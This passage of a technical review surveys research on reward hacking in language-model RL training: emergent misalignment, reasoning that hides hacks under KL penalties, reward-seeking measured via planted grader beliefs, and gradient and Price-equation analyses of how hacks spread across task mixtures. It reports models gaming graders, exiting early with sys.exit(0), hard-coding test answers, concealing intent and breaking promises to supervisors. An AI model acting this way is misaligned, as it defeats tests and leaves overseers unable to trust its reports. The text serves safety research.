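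Because of that drift under honest training, researchers studying mixtures can wrongly blame hacking for changes that would have happened anyway if they compare a model only with its own state before reinforcement learning. In the document runs, training on the documents had already raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b before reinforcement learning began. In the accidental combined runs, GPT-OSS-120b became significantly less misaligned after learning to hack.

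### Hacking that the reasoning leaves out

The UK team also found something they weren't looking for. Some of their runs penalised the model for drifting away from its starting point, a common way to keep its writing readable. In simplified form, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two choose their words, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0$, Olmo 32B reasoned openly about the hack and then used it. With $\beta = 0.02$, its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and then it hacked anyway.

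In a follow-up, UK AISI saw the same difference across three random seeds. In Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70% of the reasoning was already misleading without the penalty, and the penalty raised this to nearly 100%. The team attributes this to the hacks being simple enough to use without written reasoning. The reasoning then has no effect on the reward, so the penalty is the only consistent influence on it and pulls it back to the starting model's habit of working on the problem. When the team applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of misleading reasoning fell by about half.

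Models that admitted their hacks were about three times as misaligned on the broader tests as models that didn't. This held even when the team kept the penalty on all the text and added a small punishment for misleading reasoning, so the admission seems to matter more than the distance from the starting model. A model that repeatedly writes that it is going to cheat may learn something about itself that a model that cheats without saying so does not. Or the second model may be just as misaligned but hide it better, because it has practised leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues raise this second possibility, and the tests can't rule it out.

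The penalty also doesn't explain all the variation. In the original prompted runs, Olmo 7B averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it, although the penalty made its reasoning more misleading. The control for the prompted runs used $\beta = 0.02$, so a hacking run at $\beta = 0$ differs from it in both the hacking and the penalty.

### Why the studies disagree

Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked but scored near zero on the broader tests. One of several explanations they considered for the difference is that their models had no prior information about the hacks. From documents about reward hacking, a model might learn to treat it as a single trait associated with other bad behaviour, so that later training to hack also makes the model misbehave in those other ways. Without the documents, the model might learn hacking as just a useful skill.

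Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, provide the best evidence on this. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and described the hacks only in the prompt. The model became broadly misaligned in the runs where it learned to hack, but not in the runs where it didn't or when it was trained on a repaired version of the environment. So broad misalignment can occur without the documents. But the prompts still told the model about the hacks, and none of these studies has produced clear broad misalignment from hacks that a model found unaided.

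Training a model on documents about reward hacking can affect how broadly it misbehaves, though not always as intended. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained some copies on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. These copies spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. After learning to hack, they were more misaligned than the copies trained without documents. All four runs with documents had higher combined misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than all five runs without (0.25 to 0.36). Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone worsened results on the monitoring scenario, but a gap remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

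In a further experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack then made the model favour that kind of moral reasoning. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone, which supports the idea that what a model associates with hacking determines how hacking generalises. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than remove one, and they suspect that their approving documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment. They tested only one model and one environment.

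The choice of model also seems to matter. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on Olmo 32B with SFT, average misalignment rose by only about 4 points, and the model barely changed on Betley and colleagues' questions. Learning to hack probably wouldn't do much more to a model that resists insecure-code training. The evidence on GPT-OSS conflicts. Yudelson and Ivanov made both GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 misaligned with SFT, so they doubt that the models are immune, but Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in the GPT-OSS models they tested. The evidence on model size is also mixed. Size predicted misalignment in their SFT experiments, but in the UK study the 7-billion-parameter Olmo had the highest average misalignment, while Kimi, a far larger model, showed almost none.

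Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may have too weak a sense of self. On their account, emergent misalignment requires a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and many open models can't reliably give their own name. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post similarly suggested that Anthropic's models behave more like one consistent character across contexts, so a change in one context spreads to the others. The persona features fit this idea. So does Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that better-aligned models deteriorated more after SFT on insecure code, though they warn that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But nobody in these studies tested the idea directly by giving one copy of a model a stronger character than another and then teaching both to hack.

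Earlier safety training could have the opposite effect, by teaching a model that bending the rules in code has nothing to do with harming people, as another commenter proposed for Kimi and GPT-OSS. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini on bad advice, versions without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained version. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, safety training made no real difference. Wang and colleagues think the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. This would also explain how Yudelson and Ivanov's models could resist one kind of training and not the other. The safety-training explanation fits less well with Jose and Stastny's Llama, which became misaligned even though it was an ordinary release version trained to be a safe assistant.

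Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or philosophical discussion as misalignment, and replaced them with a stricter one. Jose and Stastny mostly used conversations led by an automated auditor, so their scores can't be compared with the UK percentages. Published results may also be biased. According to a further comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and were never published.

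Prior associations with hacking are the best supported of the four explanations, because Jose and Stastny changed them deliberately and the results changed too. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from comparing models that differ in many ways at once.

### Reward-seeking without a villain

A model that shows no malice on any test may still have learned more than a set of specific hacks. It may have become a reward-seeker, a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

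Such cases are hard to count because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and a capable model may recognise a planted grader as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses training to change what the model believes and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

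They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers lists built with a compact Python expression called a comprehension, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. If $R$ is the fraction of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

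$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants comprehensions, users want loops}) - R(\text{grader wants loops, users want comprehensions})$$

A model that aims only to serve users has a negative gap, and a reward-seeker has a positive one. The documents must give the parties conflicting preferences. In early trials that included only one party's preference, models tended to treat it as everyone's preference, so the researchers couldn't tell which party the models were trying to please. The researchers combine results across tasks using log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, instead of raw rates, because a rate already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

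To check the measure, they used SFT to train three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly ranked the grader slightly above the user for the user-pleasing model, perhaps because GPT-OSS already favoured the grader and the training hadn't fully changed this.

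The researchers then tested four checkpoints, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds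 therefore grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the two checkpoints. By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended largely on whether the documents said the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning from GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, the same starting models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS to 86 in the hacker, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. A memorised set of tricks can't easily explain the rise, because the documents never mentioned the hacks from training and choosing a comprehension over a loop isn't a hack.

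This seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's view that their models had no general drive for reward. But Højmark and colleagues told their models in advance what the grader wanted, so the models didn't have to find it out themselves, which Yudelson and Ivanov's models often failed to do. Both results also come mostly from coding, where training on hackable tasks should have its strongest effect, so neither shows that models that learned to hack seek reward in general.

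Adding honest environments also works less well against reward-seeking than against a particular hack, which those environments can penalise. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what an honest grader rewards does the task properly and earns the same reward as a well-meaning model. As Højmark and colleagues argue, training then cannot penalise the motive. The added environments could reduce the hack rate to zero yet leave the model just as ready to follow the next flawed grader it recognises.

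## How does training on one environment change behaviour in another?

All the environments in a mixture train the same model weights, so an update that raises the score in one may also raise or lower the hack rate in another. For a single small update, simple calculus predicts the direction of the change. This prediction explains much about when honest tasks help, but studies of reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics, code and logic show that it can fail badly over a whole training run.

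### The first-order rule

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, $\theta$. For each environment $i$, the gradient $g_i$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average score there fastest. One training step on a mixture moves the weights to

$$\theta + \eta \sum_i w_i \, g_i$$

where $w_i$ is the environment's weight in the mixture and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Let $H_B$ be the hack rate in some environment $B$, which may or may not be in the mixture, and let $\nabla H_B$ be the direction that raises that hack rate fastest. The step then changes the hack rate by

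$$\Delta H_B \approx \eta \sum_i w_i \, \langle g_i, \nabla H_B \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If a model had only two weights, with $g_i = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla H_B = (1, -1)$, the inner product would be $2 - 1 = 1$. The inner product also equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them.

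Training on environment $i$ also raises the hack rate in $B$ if the inner product is positive, and lowers it if the inner product is negative. If the inner product is zero, the step has no effect on hacking in $B$, however much weight environment $i$ has. The rule is "first-order" because it treats the hack rate as changing linearly, which is only accurate for small steps.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a version for single answers. After an update on one answer, the log-probability of another changes by about the learning rate, times the first answer's advantage, times the inner product of the two answers' gradients. Averaging over all pairs of answers connects this to the hack rate:

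$$\langle g_i, \nabla H_B \rangle = \mathbb{E}\big[ A_x \cdot h_y \cdot \langle \nabla \log \pi(x), \nabla \log \pi(y) \rangle \big]$$

Here $x$ is an attempt in environment $i$ with advantage $A_x$, $y$ is an attempt in $B$, and $h_y$ is 1 if $y$ is a hack and 0 if not. So a hack spreads when the attempts that score well in one environment depend on the weights in the same way as hacks in the other do. Huang and colleagues measured these overlaps for correct answers to mathematics problems. Pairs of answers that used the same method overlapped much more than pairs that used different methods, whose overlap was weak or negative. They did not look at hacks, but two early exits are presumably at least as alike as two answers that use the same method.

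### An invented example

Suppose the inner product with $\nabla H_B$ is +0.8 for hackable tasks and −0.05 for honest ones. (These numbers are purely illustrative.) If a share $p$ of the mixture is hackable, hacking in $B$ increases when

$$0.8\,p - 0.05\,(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{0.05}{0.85} \approx 5.9\%$$

When 5% of tasks are hackable, the sum is −0.0075 and hacking slowly declines. Raising the share to 10% makes the sum +0.035, and hacking spreads.

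The threshold is this low only because each hackable task in the example has 16 times the influence of an honest one. If the honest inner product were −0.4, the threshold would be 33%. If it were zero, any nonzero share of hackable tasks would spread the hack, and adding honest tasks would only slow the spread.

The lengths of the gradients matter as well as the angle between them. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on four tasks, sampling each equally often. The squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for mathematics. In a second mixture, with three mathematics datasets, it was up to 33 times as large for easy arithmetic as for the others. The models did not learn more on tasks with larger gradients, and the researchers could not explain the differences in gradient size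 by rewards, advantages or the length of the answers.

A 15-fold difference in squared length is nearly a fourfold difference in length. If the hackable tasks in the example had gradients that much longer, the threshold would drop from 5.9% to 1.6%. Training on two mixtures with the same hackable share can therefore produce very different behaviour.

### What GRPO does with a hack in a group of eight

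Under GRPO, a hack's effect on the update depends on how the rest of its group scored. The table shows the advantage of a single hack in several groups of eight, with scores of 0 or 1.

| Environment | The other seven attempts | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | All fail | +2.65 |
| Honest | All fail | 0 |
| Honest | One succeeds | −0.38 |
| Honest | Four succeed | −1 |
| Honest | All succeed | −2.65 |

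One successful hack on a hard hackable problem therefore outweighs two failed hacks on honest problems that the model solves half the time. The imbalance grows if the model rarely tries the hack in the honest environment. Suppose every hackable group contains one successful hack, but only one in ten honest groups contains a failed one, with an advantage of −1. Then it takes about 27 honest groups to offset one hackable group, even if both hacks use exactly the same weights.

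Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, notes that groups with identical scores contribute nothing to the update in an implementation without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. (With such a penalty, they would still pull the model back towards its original habits, which usually include little hacking.)

A short calculation shows how hard honest tasks push back against a hack. Let $h$ be the probability that the model tries the hack in an honest environment, and $s$ the probability that an attempt succeeds if it doesn't. Hacks always fail there, so the average score is $(1-h)s$. Raising the log-odds of hacking, $z = \log\frac{h}{1-h}$, changes this score at the rate

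$$\frac{d}{dz}\,(1-h)\,s = -h\,(1-h)\,s$$

Honest training lowers the log-odds of hacking in proportion to this quantity, though GRPO rescales the push by the spread of scores in each group. The push is zero if the model never tries the hack ($h = 0$), never does anything else ($h = 1$) or never succeeds honestly ($s = 0$). Honest tasks therefore directly discourage a hack only where the model tries it, the hack fails, and other attempts succeed. With an honest success rate of 50%, the push is about 25 times as strong when the model hacks half the time as when it hacks 1% of the time.

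In a hackable environment where the hack always works, the same calculation gives $+h(1-h)(1-s)$. The push towards hacking is strongest on problems the model can't solve and almost vanishes on problems it nearly always solves. So many honest problems that are far too hard do little to counter a few hackable ones that are also too hard, because in nearly every group of attempts at the honest problems, every attempt scores zero.

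### The indirect route

Training on honest tasks can also affect a hack that the model never tries on them, because the updates alter weights that the hack depends on in other environments. The inner product includes this effect. For example, practice on honest programming problems could make the model better at solving hackable ones, which would raise $s$ on those problems and weaken the push towards hacking.

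Some evidence suggests that different hacks use the same weights. *Proxy Reward Internalization* found internal directions for judging graders that worked across several exploits. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, an adapter (a small set of add-on weights) trained to hold one hack sometimes generalised to other hacks in other environments. If hacks share weights, honest training that weakens one could also weaken the rest.

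An honest environment's direct effect is always to lower the log-odds of the hack in that environment, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether its indirect effect raises or lowers hacking. In the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, supervised fine-tuning on honest answers alone raised hacking in most settings. Better programming skills can also help a model find loopholes.

### Transfer between honest tasks

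Researchers know much more about how training on one ordinary subject affects accuracy on another than about how hacking spreads. The studies of accuracy use reinforcement learning, mostly with answers that a program can check.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, both one domain at a time and all together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Performance in logic, predicting program behaviour and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only after training on the same kind of task. The researchers suggest that models see a lot of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning begins, so almost any training can bring out abilities they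 already have in those domains. Similarly, a hack that is common in the original training text might spread more easily than one the model has to invent, though none of these studies tested this.

Training on one task can improve performance on another task more than on the trained one. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games did poorly on the games but improved by 21.8% on algebra. Training on logic improved results on a set of pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3%.

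Effects in the other direction can be just as large. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the original model.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
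| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Mathematics and code | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| Puzzles and code | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |

Training on a mixture of mathematics and puzzles reduced accuracy on code by 22.6 points (fourth row). Under the first-order rule, the result should have fallen between those of the two environments alone, but mathematics alone reduced accuracy on code only slightly and puzzles alone slightly raised it. When the mixture also included code, the loss disappeared, and accuracy on code works out at about 74%, compared with 67% for the original model. Testing each environment on its own is therefore not enough to predict how a mixture will affect a task it leaves out.

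Some of this apparent transfer may reflect the format of answers. After training only on code, the model sometimes answered other tasks in a format the marking program couldn't read. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved on most of the same tests. The prompt template can matter even more. One model trained on puzzles scored 73.2% on a set of mathematics problems with the template used in training and 1.8% with another. Hack rates could be similarly sensitive, so a low rate on a held-out task with a new prompt format is weak evidence that the hack hasn't spread.

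### Unequal transfer and the order of training

The first-order rule also implies that, from the same starting point, a small training step on mathematics should help science as much as an equal step on science helps mathematics, because the inner product $\langle g_A, g_B \rangle$ is the same whichever gradient comes first. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found unequal effects over full runs when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. Science training raised accuracy on mathematics by 20.8 points, while mathematics training raised accuracy on science by only 9.0. Logic training raised accuracy on mathematics by 24.2 points, while mathematics training raised accuracy on logic by 9.0.

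*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar imbalance between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Training on chat prompts graded by a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Open-ended writing improved fully only when training used open-ended prompts graded by a reward model. Hacks may spread just as unevenly, so a test of whether code hacks lead to flattery is weak evidence of whether flattery leads to code hacks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* found similar increases in both directions (22.5 and 24.1 points), but this result covers only one pair of hacks in one small model.

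The rule also predicts that training order shouldn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order, but Yang and colleagues found that it matters a great deal. The table shows final accuracy after training on three subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
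| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Mixing gave the best results on science and logic, but not on mathematics. This supports training on honest and hackable environments together instead of adding the honest ones at the end. The support is limited because mathematics and science both reward correct answers, whereas a hackable environment rewards something an honest one punishes.

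### Near-zero overlap

In reinforcement learning, several groups have found almost no overlap between the gradients for mathematics and code. This is surprising given how much the two affect each other.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and compared the total change in the weights from each run. With reinforcement learning, the average cosine between the weight changes for two subjects was about $10^{-5}$, no more than expected for two random directions in so many dimensions. With supervised fine-tuning, it was between 0.1 and 1 in size, and sometimes negative. Supervised fine-tuning improved the trained subject by 4.0 points on average but worsened the others by 5.1, while reinforcement learning improved the trained subject by 6.8 and the others by 2.3. Results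 on mixing good and bad examples in supervised fine-tuning may therefore overstate how strongly tasks interfere in reinforcement learning.

Part of their explanation is that the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. If $S_k$ is the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $k$, and $\bar S$ is the average over the group, then

$$\sum_k A_k S_k = \sum_k A_k \,(S_k - \bar S)$$

When reinforcement learning compares several attempts at a task, whatever they share, such as their general style, cancels out, and only the differences between better and worse attempts affect the update. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't cancel the shared style of its example answers, so that style stays in the gradient and can interfere with other tasks.

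This explanation is less reassuring for hacks than for ordinary subjects. When one attempt in a group succeeds by exiting early and the others fail, the exit is what distinguishes the winner, so its contribution to the gradient doesn't cancel. Two coding environments with the same loophole could have strongly overlapping gradients even if honest mathematics and honest code do not. The inner product would then be large for hackable tasks and close to zero for most honest ones, much as in the invented example.

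Near-zero overlap between two tasks' gradients doesn't guarantee that training on one will leave performance on the other unchanged. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, general questions and creative writing, in that order. Accuracy on mathematics reached 66.5% after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9% after general questions and 57.7% after creative writing. Yet when they trained on all four subjects together, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and general questions stayed near zero throughout.

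They found two reasons why the overall cosine can mislead. First, it averages over parts of the network that behave differently. Some modules showed consistent conflict between mathematics and general questions while others showed the opposite. The two subjects mostly changed different neurons but used many of the same ones when answering, so a change made for one could disturb the other. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also found that conflict between chat and mathematics varied a lot from module to module. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), the interactions between prompts from five domains added up to nearly zero, although individual answers carried strong signals specific to their domain. (Some methods try to exploit or remove these local conflicts by altering the gradients.)

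The second reason is curvature. If later training moves the weights by $\delta$, the change in the loss on mathematics, a measure of error, is exactly

$$\Delta L = \langle \nabla L, \delta \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \delta \rVert^2 \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the average curvature of the loss along the way. Once the model has finished learning mathematics, $\nabla L$ is close to zero, so the first term predicts almost no effect from any later training. But the model is then like a ball at the bottom of a valley, where a move in a steep direction raises the loss even though the ground is level at the start. Along the direction that Ding and colleagues identified as harmful, the curvature was four to seven times as high as along comparable random directions. A short return to mathematics training brought accuracy back up to 66.0%, so the later stages had mostly suppressed the skill, not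 erased it.

These results conflict with the optimistic title of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, whose model kept improving as they trained it with reinforcement learning on one subject after another. Training only small add-on matrices may have limited the damage, or it may have helped that the model had already learned to reason from a stronger one. Either way, reinforcement learning doesn't always protect earlier behaviour, good or bad, from later training.

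### How the rule changes during a run

Hacking adds a further complication because the model generates its own training data. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that changing one training event in reinforcement learning affects both the later weights and the later attempts the model learns from. For example, one successful early exit makes exits more likely in the next groups, where each further success reinforces them again.

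The inner products therefore change as the hack spreads. At first the model seldom tries the hack in honest environments, so training on them barely discourages it. If the hack spreads to those environments, it fails there while honest attempts succeed, and training discourages it more strongly. Meanwhile, the hackable environments reinforce the hack less once nearly every attempt there is a hack. A mixture above the 5.9% threshold at the start of a run could fall below a higher threshold later, and hacking in the honest environments might rise and then decline.

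Transfer can also occur while the measured hack rate stays flat. When hacking is very rare in environment $B$, $\nabla H_B$ is tiny, because the model has few hacks to make more likely. An increase in the hack rate from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold rise in the odds but would probably go unnoticed in a test of a few hundred attempts. Researchers could catch it earlier by measuring the probability the model assigns to a prewritten hack, instead of waiting for the model to produce one.

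### Measurements on hacks

No study found so far has measured the inner product between the gradient of one environment and the hack rate of another. The closest work is a simulator that estimates a similar quantity from behaviour. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes: the model could either write its own test function or hard-code answers to the visible examples.

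Deng and colleagues' simulator gives each problem two sets of short lists of numbers. One set describes how attempts at that problem affect the others, and the other describes how the problem responds to attempts at them. Inner products of these lists, weighted by GRPO-style advantages, determine how much a hack on one problem changes the log-odds of hacking on another. This resembles the first-order rule, but the lists are fitted to observed behaviour instead of computed from gradients. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model in training set-ups not used in the fitting. It predicted, with an error of about 11%, the typical step at which half of all attempts would be hacks.

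The simulator also ranked problems by how much hacking them would increase hacking elsewhere. The top problem was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the model's hack returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for all others. Such blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than programs that were simply wrong but passed the visible tests, yet it eventually dominated training. A few problems may therefore matter far more than their share of the mixture suggests. But every problem in these runs had a loophole, so the results don't show how well problems without loopholes would have limited hacking.

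Other researchers have studied the gradients of hacks within a single environment. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients of hacking and honest answers formed separate clusters, distinct enough to detect hacks with a score of around 80% on logic and code (F1, which combines missed hacks and false alarms). *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main direction of the weight changes turned more during a run in which the model learned to hack than during a clean run. Both results suggest that hacking and honest problem-solving move the weights in different directions. But honest training would undo a hack only if those directions were opposite, which these results don't show.

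Measuring the inner products directly may be difficult. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a small model by giving extra reward for a nonsense word, then used gradients to look for the training attempts responsible. The method picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but so did ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. The results for individual attempts changed between training runs, and even when the same model generated a fresh set of answers.

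In all three runs, however, the gradient for the nonsense word alone, rather than the whole answer, was positively aligned with the gradient for that word in the model's own responses, with cosines from 0.11 to 0.30. These are thousands of times larger than the overlap Zhu and colleagues found between whole subjects, though the two studies compared different things. A command such as `sys.exit(0)` is also short, so researchers could compare its gradients in different environments. That would be harder for sycophancy, which can be spread over an entire answer.

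## How large a share of hackable tasks is enough for hacking to take hold?

The share of bad tasks or examples that visibly changed a model's behaviour ranged from about 1% to 75% across experiments. These figures count different things, and most come from supervised fine-tuning. The first-order rule gives a threshold only if the gradients are known, but a simpler calculation using average scores shows what kind of hacking we can prevent by diluting the hackable tasks with other tasks.

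### Three ways to behave

As before, $p$ is the hackable share of the mixture and $s$ is the model's success rate when it doesn't hack. Assume that the hack always works on hackable tasks and never on honest ones, and that both kinds are equally hard. The table compares three ways a model could behave.

| Behaviour | Average score | If $p = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never hacks | $s$ | 0.30 |
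| Always hacks | $p$ | 0.10 |
| Hacks only where it works | $p + (1-p)\,s$ | 0.37 |

Hacking every task earns more reward than honest work only if $p$ is greater than $s$. A model that called `sys.exit(0)` on every task in this mixture would earn a third of what it could earn honestly. If the problems were so hard that the model solved only 5% of them, exiting early would earn more at the same 10% share. The threshold for indiscriminate hacking therefore rises as the tasks get easier or the model improves.

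A model that hacks only where hacking works earns $p(1-s)$ more reward on average than one that always works honestly, where $p$ is the share of hackable tasks and $s$ is the honest success rate. This gain is positive if any task is hackable and honest work ever fails. With $s = 0.3$, cutting the hackable share from 10% to 1% reduces the gain from 0.07 to 0.007 but doesn't remove it. GRPO also compares attempts at the same prompt, so a hack's advantage doesn't depend on the average score over the mixture. If one attempt at a hard problem hacks successfully and the rest fail, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its environment makes up 10% of the mixture or 1%, although this happens less often at 1%.

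A model doesn't need to tell the environments apart perfectly. If it hacks a fraction $a$ of the hackable tasks and a fraction $b$ of the honest ones, it scores better than a model that never hacks when

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{(1-p)\,s}{p\,(1-s)}$$

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so for hacking to take hold, the model has to be about four times as likely to hack a hackable task as an honest one. At a 1% share, it has to be 42 times as likely. Lowering the share of hackable tasks prevents indiscriminate hacking and makes selective hacking harder, but it can't stop a model that recognises the flawed environments. There is good evidence that models tell contexts apart.

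These scores show which behaviour gets the most reward, but whether the model learns that behaviour depends on what it does at the start of training.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait in a population changes under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for reinforcement learning, where the population is a model's possible answers.

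Let $v$ be 1 if an answer is a hack and 0 if it isn't, so that the average of $v$ is the hack rate $H$. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$, which is above 1 for answers that become more likely. The hack rate then changes by

$$\Delta H = \text{Cov}(\omega, v) + \mathbb{E}[\omega \, \Delta v]$$

The first term is the covariance between the trait and its reinforcement. It is positive if hacks gain more probability than other answers. The second term accounts for changes in the trait of a given answer after the update. An answer that calls `sys.exit(0)` is a hack whichever version of the model wrote it, so $\Delta v = 0$ and the second term is zero. This is true of any trait that depends only on the prompt and the output. For a trait inside the model, such as the activity of a feature, the second term can matter, because the same text may produce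 different activity after the update.

The first term follows from the definition of an average. The new hack rate is the average of $\omega v$ under the old probabilities, and the average of $\omega$ is 1 because the new probabilities sum to 1. The change is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\omega v] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[v]$, which is the covariance. If 10% of answers are hacks and a step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the hack rate rises to 15%.

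Soubki and colleagues mainly study traits that the reward doesn't target, which they call hitchhikers. Their example comes from the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who selected silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations had foxes with floppy ears and curled tails. Hacking in an honest environment would also be a hitchhiker. That environment doesn't reward hacking, but hacking can become more common there because training rewards similar answers in other environments.

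For a fixed mixture of tasks, the change in the overall hack rate is also a weighted average:

$$\Delta H = p \, \Delta H_{\text{hackable}} + (1-p) \, \Delta H_{\text{honest}}$$

If 10% of tasks are hackable, an increase of 18 percentage points in the hack rate on those tasks and a decrease of 2 points on the other 90% cancel exactly. The overall hack rate would look stable while the model was learning to hack selectively, so researchers need to measure the rate in each environment separately.

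The Price equation is an identity, so it is always true, but it can't be used to make predictions because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a form of accounting. The first-order rule does make a prediction, but only for a small step.

The researchers first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. GRPO rewarded answers according to a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how common a second trait was among the good answers. Although the reward ignored this trait, it became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. If no answer had the trait, its frequency couldn't change, just as training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries.

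### A shortcut that is sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four answer options. Every prompt contained a hint such as "My guess is B", except in a control run without hints. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, and in each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

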